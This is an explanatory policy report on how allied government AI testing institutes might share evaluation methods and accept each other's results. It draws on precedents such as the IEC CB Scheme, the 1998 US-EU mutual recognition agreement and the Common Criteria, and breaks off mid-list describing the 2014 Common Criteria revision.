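# Shared AI testing standards among allied governments, and whether they can become global norms

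## How a test comes to be shared between countries

Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding agents and similar products. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its mandate is to write guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Both institutes took their present names in 2025. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts eleven jurisdictions with such institutes. Ten institutes, including AISI and CAISI, cooperate in the International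 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

Developers usually release the same model in many countries at once, so governments have to decide when to accept each other's test results. Suppose AISI finds that a new model gives little help to someone trying to break into a bank's computers. Japan's institute could rely on that finding or test the model from scratch. Trade officials have faced this choice for decades with stoves, cars and medicines, and most of the vocabulary and theory comes from them.

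### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A team might measure whether a model can find a security flaw in software, how often it misleads users without being told to, or whether a determined user can get it to comply with a dangerous request.

The Network's members have written down how to do this, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the steps. Evaluators decide what they want to find out and pick a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They fix the settings under which the model produces its answers. They also work on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning the model until the test shows what it can do. This matters because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt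 may succeed with a good one. Then they score the answers, and they keep logs so that they can trace their own errors.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result a lot. For example, if a hypothetical model solves a certain kind of hacking task on one attempt in five, a team that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20 per cent, while a team that allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt works will report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both results are correct, but a minister who saw only the percentages would think the teams had tested different models.

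An evaluation usually combines many such tests. When CAISI ranked the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against its rivals, it used nine public benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and an internal test called PortBench, according to the newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models*. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Any other institute can rerun the public benchmarks, but it would need CAISI's cooperation to repeat PortBench. Even a government that trusts CAISI could therefore check only part of the ranking by itself.

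### A gas stove, and four things to agree on

A standard is a written, agreed way of doing or measuring something. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) uses a gas stove to explain why standards are useful. A standard for the stove might specify how to build the oven so that the parts do not expand in the heat and let gas escape. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) likewise defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory" (reproduced by the American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2022), and calls the mandatory kind a technical regulation. If nearly every manufacturer follows a standard although no law requires it, the practice has become a de facto norm.

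Someone then has to show that the stove meets the standard, through testing, inspection or certification. This is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies assessments by who carries them out. A manufacturer that tests its own stove carries out a first-party assessment, a buyer that tests it carries out a second-party one, and a laboratory with no stake on either side carries out a third-party one. The vocabulary groups regulators with buyers, on the ground that they represent the interests of users. That grouping is odd for AI, where people more often call any tester that is neither the developer nor its customer a third-party evaluator. The rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

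A foreign official who reads a laboratory's certificate cannot tell whether the laboratory is competent. Accreditation, an authority's formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent, addresses this problem. In the European Union, a laboratory must seek accreditation from its national accreditation body, as European Accreditation's *What is accreditation?* explains. The national bodies regularly evaluate one another so that they can keep trusting one another. The European Commission (2013) described two worldwide associations that do the same job across continents, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for bodies that accredit certifiers and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for those that accredit laboratories.

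Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. Accreditation makes it easier but is not enough on its own. Two accreditation bodies may vouch for each other's laboratories while the ministry that controls stove sales still insists on a domestic test. Membership of these associations is therefore weak evidence of a country's capacity for cross-border AI cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, treats a country's signature of an IAF or ILAC arrangement as one sign of that capacity. The signature shows that the country has a working system for recognition, but not that any of its laboratories can test an advanced AI model.

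Governments can therefore agree on four different things, and they can agree on some without the others.

| What governments agree on | For a gas stove | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The method | How hot to run the oven, and how much leakage to allow | Which tasks, how many attempts, how to score |
| The competence of the tester | Which laboratories may run the test | Which institutes or companies may run the evaluation |
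| The acceptance of results | Whether a certificate from abroad counts | Whether one institute's finding spares the developer a second test |
| The consequence of a bad result | A ban, a recall or a warning label | A delayed release, extra safeguards or nothing at all |

Governments can agree on a test method and still require different tests, as happened with car crashes. In June 2004 experts introduced a "World Side Impact Dummy" that American and European participants had agreed on. Büthe and Mattli wrote six years later that the safety agencies on the two sides still used different dummies, and that car and airbag makers still had to go through at least two sets of tests. The consequence of a bad result is usually the hardest of the four to share, because it affects a government's power to decide what people may sell on its territory. The ten cases that follow differ mainly in which of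 the four the governments settled.

### What recognition saves

Suppose, to use invented figures, that developers release four important models a year and each of ten countries wants an evaluation of every one. If no country recognises another's results, that takes 4 × 10 = 40 evaluations a year. If all ten accept a single result for each model, it takes four. If only six of the ten recognise one another's results, those six need one evaluation per model between them and the other four countries need one each, so the total is 4 × (1 + 4) = 20. Recognition among six countries therefore saves 20 evaluations a year, more than half of the 36 that recognition among all ten would save.

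If governments agreed only on the method, there would still be 40 tests, because each government would run its own. But each developer would prepare for one kind of test instead of ten.

The case for countries recognising one another's test results is old and mostly uncontroversial in trade policy. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Recommendations on Regulatory Cooperation and Standardization Policies* (2021) urges governments to help build multilateral agreements for doing so, and to avoid repeat assessments that safety and public health do not justify. Companies care about delay at least as much as about fees. The WTO's *Thematic sessions on conformity assessment procedures* (2016) reports a survey in which firms from Chinese Taipei (the WTO's name for Taiwan) named saved time as the main benefit of having their products assessed at home, ahead of easier communication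 with the laboratory and lower cost. Time probably matters even more to AI developers, who often replace a model within months.

Still, some of the 36 evaluations that full recognition would remove are useful. A second team sometimes catches what the first one missed, which matters in a field as young as AI testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* repeats a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current techniques often fail to predict how a model will perform in real use. If ten governments rely on one flawed evaluation, all ten share its errors. A stove also stays the same after the laboratory tests it, whereas developers keep changing a model, and the tools they connect to it, after release. Governments that recognise each other's results might do well to pay for a few duplicate tests.

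### Whose method wins

Most of the saving depends on a common method, and each government would prefer its own because its staff already know how to run it and its old results would stay comparable with its new ones. Game theorists' standard model for this situation is the mixed-motive coordination game. Its older name is the battle of the sexes, which people have largely stopped using (Henry Farrell, 2024, *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*). The table below uses the payoffs from MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, in arbitrary units. Each box shows government A's payoff first and government B's second.

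| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria in which the governments agree, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If both use A's method, A receives 3 and B receives 2, and either would fall to 0 by switching alone. If both use B's method, the same holds with the payoffs reversed. Once they have settled on either method, neither has a reason to cheat, so the agreement needs no enforcement. The difficulty is agreeing on which method to use, because nothing in the table favours one over the other.

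In another equilibrium, each government chooses at random. B is indifferent between the two methods when 2*p* = 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that A insists on its own method, so *p* = 3/5. By symmetry, B also insists on its own method three times in five. The two then match in only 12 cases out of 25, and each receives 1.2 on average. A government that agrees at the outset to use the other's method receives 2, so in this model even the government that gives way does better than it would when both choose at random.

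Either country can break the tie by moving first. If A publicly adopts its method and cannot easily go back, B can no longer negotiate and must either follow and receive 2 or hold out and receive 0. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes this as a simple form of market leadership, in which one party makes an irrevocable choice and the others follow. The paper contrasts it with a committee, where the parties talk before anyone commits. Governments can use both routes for AI. For example, an institute can publish its own test software in the same month that it meets with the others to discuss a common approach.

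A government with a very large market loses less from a mismatch, since developers will meet its requirements anyway in order to sell there. Suppose that A receives 2.5, instead of the zero in the table, when each side keeps its own method. A now does better with its own method whatever B does (3 instead of 0 if B adopts A's method, 2.5 instead of 2 if B keeps its own). B's best reply is to adopt A's method, and this is the only equilibrium. A's payoff could also be 2.5 if A distrusted B and was content to test alone. If B felt the same way, both would keep their own methods and the saving would be lost.

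The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such disputes over radio, telecommunications and satellites in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that states were disagreeing over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that their relative power settled the choice. The frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing, like the 3, 2 and 2, 3 boxes above. In his account, power also determined whether there were common rules at all. States agreed on rules for sharing the radio spectrum, where no country could get its way alone, but not for remote sensing by satellite, where power was lopsided and states disagreed about the basic principles.

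Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from the same game but reach a different answer about who wins. They studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies whose committees write most international product standards. A firm gains the first-mover position there by hearing of a new standard early and having a national organisation that can speak for the whole country. European countries usually have one standards organisation each, while the United States has hundreds that compete with one another and share information only with their own members.

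Their survey of 1,385 managers and experts at firms in the United States and four European countries supports this. By the public enquiry stage, the last point at which a firm can still influence the text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew that a standard was coming, against fewer than 70 per cent of American ones. Most on both sides rated early involvement as important to getting their way (79 per cent in Europe, 73 per cent in the United States). American firms also found more often than European ones that the first draft differed from their existing practice, which is evidence against the idea that the biggest economy simply writes the rules. In their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence in these bodies does not follow from states' economic power.

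Krasner studied states that bargained directly, while Mattli and Büthe studied firms that worked through private committees with their own rules, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI testing has features of both. The institutes belong to governments, and the United States is home to many of the leading developers, which gives it the kind of leverage Krasner described. But much of the institutes' joint work is drafting technical documents, where people who arrive early with a finished text have the advantage. Mattli and Büthe's survey dates from 2001 and 2002 and covered manufacturing industries such as chemicals and steel, so its percentages should not be applied to AI.

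### How a voluntary standard spreads

A standard that two or three governments share is far from a global norm. No one can order the rest of the world to adopt it, so it has to spread by other means.

Market access is the strongest of these. If a country lets in only products that meet a given standard, foreign firms will meet it to sell there, and many will then build everything to that standard because a single production line is cheaper. Büthe and Mattli describe how one agency's specification can become the de facto standard this way when the agency controls the most desirable market. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the market is the European Union's. World trade rules add some pressure by obliging governments to base technical regulations on international standards where they can.

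Procurement can spread a test without a new law. A ministry that buys software, or a company that buys parts in bulk, can make the test a condition of the order, and suppliers that want the contract will comply.

Liability can also spread a standard, even one that customers have never heard of. Büthe and Mattli point out that a shop that sells a gas stove without a common safety feature may be held liable in court, and so may the technician who installs it. Shops and technicians therefore insist on the standard, and an insurer that covers the shop has the same reason to ask for the certificate. For AI, this depends on courts and insurers treating a particular evaluation as the mark of reasonable care, which they can hardly do before evaluators have agreed on one.

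Free tools matter more for AI than they did for stoves, because a large part of an AI test is software that anyone can copy. In July 2026 AISI showed the other institutes its newly released Engineering Playbook, one of several evaluation tools presented at a Network meeting in Seoul. A small institute that builds on another institute's code also adopts many of the other institute's choices about settings and scoring, often without formally deciding to.

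The last reason to share a test is the cost of running two systems at once. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe firms that face so many overlapping AI frameworks that they cannot tell which to follow, or whom to hire to check that they comply. Such firms have good reason to press governments for a single test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says that AI companies would like the government institutes to harmonise their methods to some degree. That is a reasonable guess, but a company may prefer to keep several tests if it expects to fail the common one or finds one country's test easier to pass.

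## Electrical product safety: a certificate scheme that spread and a treaty that stalled

Makers of electrical appliances would like to prove once that a product is safe and use that proof everywhere. Two attempts to make this possible have had very different results. The CB Scheme (CB stands for certification bodies), under the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced 134,387 certificates in 2025, according to IEC (2026). The other attempt was a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union. Its part on electrical safety never led to the recognition of any European laboratory, and the EU suspended its own obligations under that part in January 2003.

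### One coffee machine, one test

Suppose a Slovenian company wants to sell its office coffee machines in Singapore. It first applies to a national certification body in Slovenia that belongs to the scheme. IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, runs the scheme, and *What is the IECEE CB scheme*, a guide from the testing company Element, describes the steps. The certifier passes the application to one of its test laboratories, and the manufacturer sends the laboratory a sample machine with its circuit diagrams, component list and instruction manual. The laboratory tests the machine against the IEC standard for that kind of product and writes a report. The certifier reviews the report and, if it finds no problems, issues a CB test certificate.

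The manufacturer then takes the report and the certificate to a certifier in Singapore, which can grant its national mark without repeating the tests. The CB certificate is for certifiers, and buyers see only the national mark.

Countries do not all follow the IEC standards exactly. One might use a different plug or mains voltage, and another might set a stricter limit on how hot a handle may get. The scheme allows these national differences, but members must send every one to the IECEE secretariat for publication, according to TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. The Slovenian laboratory can look up what Singapore requires and add those tests to the first round. If it does not, the certifier in Singapore can run them later. Intertek, another testing company, advises manufacturers to have the first laboratory run all the tests, because this saves time and requires fewer samples.

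This lets countries start the scheme without first settling whose method to use for every part of the test. They use a common method for most of it and publish a list of the parts where they differ. The saving shrinks as these lists grow, and IECEE considers it essential that national standards stay reasonably close to the international ones.

### How certifiers check one another

The certifier in Singapore has reason to believe the Slovenian report because the scheme's members inspect each other, a process called peer assessment. A team of experts from other members visits each applicant and checks whether it meets ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers. IECEE's brochure *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) presents these checks as the basis of the system.

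The visits continue after a member joins. CQC (2025), a Chinese certifier, described a reassessment in which experts from Singapore and Slovenia examined its technical competence, management and staff training. Assessors have a reason to be strict, because their own employers may later have to rely on the laboratory's reports, but they may also be lenient because the people they are inspecting may one day inspect them. CQC's account mentions high praise and no shortcomings, but a company's own news page would probably report that whether the assessors were strict or lenient.

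Some of the testing takes place in manufacturers' own laboratories. IEC counted 2,101 "client testing facilities" in 2025, which Nemko, a Norwegian certifier, describes as manufacturers' laboratories that the scheme accepts. A shared testing system can therefore use a manufacturer's own equipment, provided an outside certifier still reviews the results.

The scheme grew out of a smaller European one. According to *IECEE CB Scheme*, a page from NEMA, the American association of electrical manufacturers, European certifiers had begun recognising one another through peer review in a body called the CEE, which merged with the IEC in 1985. The United States was an observer for many years before joining the CB Scheme in 1992. Members issued 15,893 certificates in 1999, more than eight times as many as in 1992, and 24,259 in 2001. The 2025 figure is about five and a half times that of 2001.

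Nemko's *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* reports 54 member countries, 94 certification bodies and 577 testing laboratories. IECEE says that countries without their own certification body also accept CB reports and certificates. For a voluntary scheme, this is a great success. But the yearly totals count certificates issued, not how often a certifier abroad granted its mark without asking for anything more. World trade in electronics also grew a lot over the same years, which would have raised the totals even if the scheme had not become more popular.

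### What an American laboratory may still demand

If the manufacturer also wants to sell its coffee machine to American offices, it has to satisfy the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which requires most electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory that OSHA has recognised. According to OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a laboratory seeking recognition must show that it can do the tests, is independent of manufacturers and employers, and has sound procedures for reports and complaints. OSHA staff visit the laboratory before recognising it and audit it on site every year afterwards.

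An OSHA-recognised laboratory can use a CB test report from abroad if OSHA has approved the laboratory to do so. But American test standards still apply, and the laboratory remains responsible for deciding whether to approve the product. It must also arrange regular factory inspections, typically two to four a year, to check that the products made there match the one tested. OSHA does not accept the foreign certificate by itself, and has noted that the EU does not directly accept such certificates either.

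IECEE advertises the CB Scheme as "one test, one certificate". The coffee machine's test results are largely accepted abroad, but each national approval is still a separate decision, and some approvals carry conditions that last as long as the factory keeps producing.

### A treaty in six parts

The 1998 agreement was more ambitious. The European Community, the part of the EU that made its trade agreements at the time, signed it with the United States in London on 18 May, and it took effect on 1 December. According to *Transatlantic MRAs* (2015), a study by the think tank CEPS, expectations of the agreement's gains were high.

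The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has a framework of general rules and six sector annexes, which cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's electrical interference disturbs other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Each annex has its own procedures, and some include a transitional period for the two sides to build confidence in each other. Four agencies negotiated the annexes for the United States, each handling the sectors it regulated.

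Each party kept its own safety rules but promised to accept the other's laboratories as competent to test products against those rules. A German laboratory would test a product for the American market against American requirements, and an American laboratory would do the reverse. Under the electrical safety annex, a German laboratory could have had the same status as a laboratory that OSHA recognised in the United States. It could then have approved a coffee machine for American offices without involving an American laboratory.

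To get that status, the laboratory would first go to its own government. The German ministry would assess it under OSHA's procedures and send OSHA a complete proposal. The United States would agree or object, and a joint committee, in which each side had one vote, would add the laboratory to a list. Under the annex, OSHA "shall rely on" the European authorities for on-site reviews.

### Why the electrical safety annex failed

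Almost four years after the agreement took effect, the list was still empty. The European Commission's *Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om suspension af EU's forpligtelser* (2002), the Danish text of its proposal to suspend the annex, attributes this to OSHA's insistence that its own regulations allowed only OSHA to assess European laboratories on site. In OSHA's view, the agreement only made those laboratories eligible to apply to its ordinary programme.

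OSHA's introduction of fees for applications and on-site assessments made this worse, because a European laboratory would have had to pay its own government for one assessment and OSHA for another. The Commission pointed out that the agreement barred each side from charging for assessment services that the other provided. OSHA did recognise one laboratory that Germany had designated, but through its usual procedure, so the laboratory never appeared on the treaty's list.

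The two sides consulted many times. According to the Commission, OSHA rejected every European proposal, and OSHA's own suggestions for building confidence would have required renegotiating the annex. Meanwhile, the EU still had to accept American laboratories. The Commission proposed suspending the annex on 2 October 2002, although most of the European industry associations it had consulted wanted to keep it as a tool for wider cooperation with American regulators. The Commission chose suspension over termination because a suspended annex could be restored quickly, and because removing the annex altogether would have required American consent, without which the whole agreement would have ended.

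Ministers adopted the decision on 21 January 2003, and it took effect on publication on 28 January. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) gives two main grounds. The United States had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising European laboratories, which had denied European products access to the market. It had also failed to maintain legal authority capable of carrying out the annex, in particular the provision for OSHA to rely on European on-site assessments.

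Both documents give the European side of the dispute. The annex supports them on the main point, since "shall rely on" gives OSHA little basis to insist on its own visits. But the annex also has the United States decide on each laboratory "exercising its authority under its law", and it commits OSHA only to "consider" changes to regulations and legislation. The negotiators seem to have promised something OSHA's regulations did not yet allow, hoping that someone would change them later.

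### Telephones and medicines

The annexes for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility did much better. Of the 30 entries in USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, a list from the US trade negotiator's office, 24 record the joint committee adding laboratories under one or both of these annexes, and none records it adding one for electrical safety. The committee was still adding laboratories after the suspension. The U.S.-EU MRA Joint Committee's *Decision No 25/2003* (2003) added them for telecommunications in September 2003. NIST is still the American authority for both annexes.

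The electrical dispute could have stalled these sectors too, because the original text allowed the electromagnetic compatibility annex to move into full operation only once a "representative number" of laboratories had won acceptance for electrical safety. The joint committee amended the transitional arrangements in its second decision and began listing laboratories in its third, so the link did not block the annex permanently.

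The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications equipment, had also changed its own system. It had previously certified new equipment itself, but from 1998 it let private laboratories do so, according to *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005). After that, relying on private laboratories in Europe was a much smaller step. Large companies on both sides of the Atlantic had pressed for this kind of change.

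The medicines annex covered inspections of drug factories, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts often carried out separately at the same sites. The annex allowed them to rely on each other's inspections if their systems were "equivalent", meaning comparable enough to give adequate information, though not necessarily identical. The FDA was as reluctant as OSHA to accept foreign findings, according to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, and the annex did not come into full operation.

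In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which gave the FDA explicit authority to recognise foreign inspections. An amended annex took effect on 1 November 2017. By then the FDA had found the inspectorates of eight EU countries capable. It added the last of the 28 member states in July 2019.

### Was trust the difference?

One explanation for these results is that recognition works where regulators already trust each other's laboratories and fails where a treaty imposes it on an unwilling agency. The CB Scheme started among European certifiers who had been checking each other's work, and the FDA accepted European inspections after assessing the inspectorates one by one. OSHA, by contrast, refused when the treaty required it to rely on foreign governments' assessments from the start.

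However, OSHA was willing to use some foreign test results. The table compares what it accepted under the CB Scheme with what the annex called for.

| | CB Scheme | Electrical safety annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the European laboratory | Experts from other members of the scheme | The laboratory's own government |
| What the European laboratory supplies | A test report | A full approval for American workplaces |
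| Who takes responsibility for the approval | A laboratory that OSHA recognises and audits | The European laboratory |

OSHA objected to letting another government decide which laboratories were competent to approve equipment for American workers. Distrust of European engineers is a poor explanation for the refusal, because the same European laboratory could appear in both columns, and OSHA had also recognised the German laboratory once OSHA could use its own procedure.

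For AI, this suggests that an institute such as AISI may find it easier to get other governments to use its test reports than to get them to accept its conclusions. A government can read a report, add its own tests and still make its own decision.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that OSHA itself negotiated the electrical safety annex, so the treaty was not simply imposed on it. They also report that American trade officials pushed harder for the agreement than the regulators did, so OSHA may have signed under pressure. The agency also faced legal limits. It can change its safety rules only if it shows, with substantial evidence, that the new rules will give workers a high degree of protection. A paper funded by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American business lobby, argues that regulators with domestic mandates would need new powers from legislators before they could recognise foreign safety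 decisions. The FDA's experience fits this argument well. OSHA could perhaps have amended its regulations on laboratory visits without Congress, but no official text settles whether it was unable or unwilling to do so.

A stronger rival explanation is that American companies had nothing to gain. The EU lets manufacturers of most ordinary electrical goods declare for themselves that a product meets the rules, without an outside laboratory. American manufacturers could therefore sell in Europe with or without the annex, while European manufacturers needed an OSHA-recognised laboratory to sell to American workplaces. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that no American group pressed for the annex to go ahead. Laboratories that OSHA already recognised would only have gained competitors. On this account, the annex could have failed even if OSHA had trusted Europe's ministries, because nobody in Washington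 had a reason to push a reluctant agency.

The FCC case is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because the regulator was open to private laboratories and companies also wanted the agreement. Both conditions were missing in the electrical sector.

Differences in liability law and enforcement also matter, but mainly to a later dispute. In 2008 the European Commission formally asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, as the EU does. It argued that this was safe because of product liability law, consumer protection, enforcement and manufacturers' duty to keep proof of compliance. Under such a system, a manufacturer that sells a dangerous machine faces court action or a recall afterwards.

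OSHA turned the request down in 2010. It had no power to recall or ban products, and it estimated that policing declarations would cost about $360 million a year, against roughly $1 million for its laboratory programme. It also compared injury figures for 2005, when electrical injuries that it linked to equipment kept 0.46 American workers in every 100,000 off work for at least three days. The nearest European figure was 0.87. These figures gave OSHA a reason to be cautious, but they do not show which system is safer, because OSHA conceded "obvious problems" in comparing the two sets of data and neither counted injuries from products that broke the rules.

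This difference explains the 2010 refusal better than it explains the annex's failure. The annex kept the American requirement for an independent laboratory and changed only who could vouch for that laboratory, so it did not require OSHA to accept anyone's declaration. Europe's reliance on declarations probably still hurt the annex, because it gave American manufacturers free access to Europe and left the EU with little to offer in return.

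European industry has continued to press for recognition. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, called for a new agreement on machinery and related electrical equipment, under which OSHA would again recognise European laboratories. ZVEI (2023), the German electrical industry's association, expected full recognition only in the long term, after the two sides had aligned their technical standards. As a first step, it proposed that the laboratories OSHA already recognises in the United States start to recognise one another.

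## Common Criteria: how allied governments merged their computer security tests

In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, provided a laboratory had tested the product under a shared set of rules, the Common Criteria. This agreement was narrower than the one on product tests that the United States and the European Community signed the same year. The Common Criteria arrangement now has 36 members. It is the closest precedent for shared AI testing, because the products consist largely of software, the testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and several members' representatives work for defence or security agencies.

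### Three rulebooks become one

The US Department of Defense published the first of the earlier rulebooks in the 1980s. It was officially called the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), but most people called it the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It drew on work at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. The Orange Book specified the security features a computer needed for each grade.

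In May 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their national rules in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The European Commission published a revised version a year later. ITSEC left the choice of security features largely to the manufacturer and graded how thoroughly evaluators had checked them. In 1993 Canada published criteria based on the American ones, and evaluators from both countries used the Canadian version.

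A company that sold an operating system to defence ministries on both sides of the Atlantic could now face several evaluations of the same product. The main reason for merging the tests was to spare such companies the repetition. Governments probably stood to gain too, since a manufacturer might decide that selling to a small country's ministry was not worth another evaluation. Canada, the United States and the four ITSEC countries wrote the Common Criteria together, and in 1999 it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

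In the coordination game described earlier, one government has to give up its own method. These six governments partly avoided that by writing a large catalogue of possible requirements and a common way of checking them, and letting buyers and manufacturers choose which requirements applied to each kind of product. This made agreement easier in the 1990s, but it also meant that two countries could follow the same standard and still set different requirements.

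### One router, from claim to certificate

Suppose a company wanted to sell a new router to government offices in Sweden and the United States in 2021. It would first write a security target, a document that identifies the exact product and version, the threats it should resist and the security functions it offers. The company would pick these functions from the standard's catalogue. For example, the router might block changes to its settings until an administrator logs in, and record failed login attempts.

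The company used a protection profile, which sets the security requirements for a whole class of products, in this case network devices. It could have written its own list instead. Without a profile, two firewalls can earn certificates for meeting quite different requirements, and a buyer who reads only the certificates will not notice.

A profile typically also sets how thorough the evaluation must be. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, the cheapest, to EAL7, the strictest. At higher levels, the manufacturer hands over more design documents and the evaluators do more testing. The level shows how closely the evaluators checked the claims in the security target, so a product with few security functions can still reach a high level. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that EAL4+ (EAL4 with some extra requirements) was the most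 common level among both products and profiles.

The manufacturer then took its evidence to a licensed laboratory, usually a private company. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the laboratory checked whether the evidence matched the security target, ran its own tests and searched for vulnerabilities. It reported to the national certification body, which reviewed the work and issued the certificate. Sweden's certification body was CSEC, part of the defence procurement agency.

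The American certification body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists its address as a Department of Defense office at Fort Meade, Maryland. NIAP could add the router to its list of approved products based on the Swedish certificate. The company was wise to use an approved profile, because the American scheme evaluates products only against approved profiles.

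NIAP does list products evaluated under other countries' schemes. atsec, a company that has run evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, counts 52 products on NIAP's list that it evaluated this way, 33 of them under the Swedish scheme. The figure covers only one company, but it is more direct evidence of acceptance abroad than the CB Scheme's yearly totals.

### An arrangement without treaty force

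The 1998 promise has since become the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which is not a treaty. Under an earlier text on the Common Criteria website, each member "should recognise" certificates that other members have authorised, which is softer than the "shall rely on" in the electrical safety annex.

Members can also reject a certificate when they need a product to protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a ministry that rejects the Swedish router for its secret network should still accept the certificate for its ordinary offices. A 1999 European agreement has the same exception (SOG-IS, 2022). SOG-IS, a group of senior European information security officials, published the text.

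This exception probably explains much of the arrangement's success, because governments gave up no control over the products they care about most, those that guard their secrets. OSHA had no comparable exception under the electrical safety annex. The arrangement's members also check one another's certification bodies, much as certifiers do in the CB Scheme.

A country can join as an issuer, which has its own certification body, or as a consumer, which only accepts certificates from others. It can also leave or change roles. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that Singapore withdrew in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly, returned a year later as a consumer, and became an issuer in January 2019. The United Kingdom, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises other countries' certificates.

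The Common Criteria website listed 18 issuers and 18 consumers in August 2026. The issuers are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as consumers in 2025. The scheme began among five Western allies and now includes countries such as Pakistan and Ethiopia, so a recognition scheme can spread well beyond an alliance.

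China and Russia are on neither list. Both have adopted ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard, so they use the same method as the members but are outside the agreement to accept each other's results. The political scientist Jan Kallberg doubted in 2012 that trust in the certificates would hold across geopolitical boundaries. The membership lists partly support his view, although they do not show whether China and Russia chose to stay out.

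### Why manufacturers pay

An evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large automated analysis of Common Criteria certificates. No general law requires manufacturers to have their products evaluated, but many do so because of purchasing rules. From July 2002, for example, American policy required agencies to choose evaluated products when they bought commercial security products for national security systems, such as those that handle military or intelligence information.

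In a few markets the requirement is law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) mentions EU rules that require particular protection profiles for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel, and for devices that create legally recognised electronic signatures.

Demand for certification can also fall. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates, it cited "limited UK market and developer demand", Common Criteria reported. It had also concluded that evaluating individual products had come to matter less compared with good system design and a quick response to new threats. Britain lost little by stopping, because its buyers could still rely on certificates issued elsewhere. If many countries did the same, few would be left to run the tests.

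Whether purchasing rules could do as much for AI evaluations depends on how much governments buy. Defence ministries were important customers for secure operating systems in the 1990s, but an AI developer with many millions of private users might do without a ministry's order.

### The revision of 2014

By the 2010s, manufacturers had complained for years about the cost and paperwork of evaluations. In 2007, critics in the American trade press argued that evaluators mostly assessed documents, that American evaluations included a full source code analysis only at EAL7, and that products were often obsolete by the time the work was finished. Janovsky and colleagues likewise say that evaluations focus mainly on the development process, on the assumption that a sound process will probably lead to a secure product.

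Letting each country write its own protection profiles had made the merger possible, but it also brought back some of the duplication that the merger was supposed to end. A manufacturer might still have to certify one product several times. Dag Ströman, the Swedish official who chaired the arrangement's management committee, spoke of "similar but disparate national requirements".

In September 2012 the committee published a plan for reform, and on 8 September 2014 all 26 member governments ratified a revised arrangement. It narrowed what they promised to recognise. The old version had covered certificates up to EAL4. After a transition of three years, the new one covered only two kinds:

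- evaluations at EAL1 or EAL2, against any security target;
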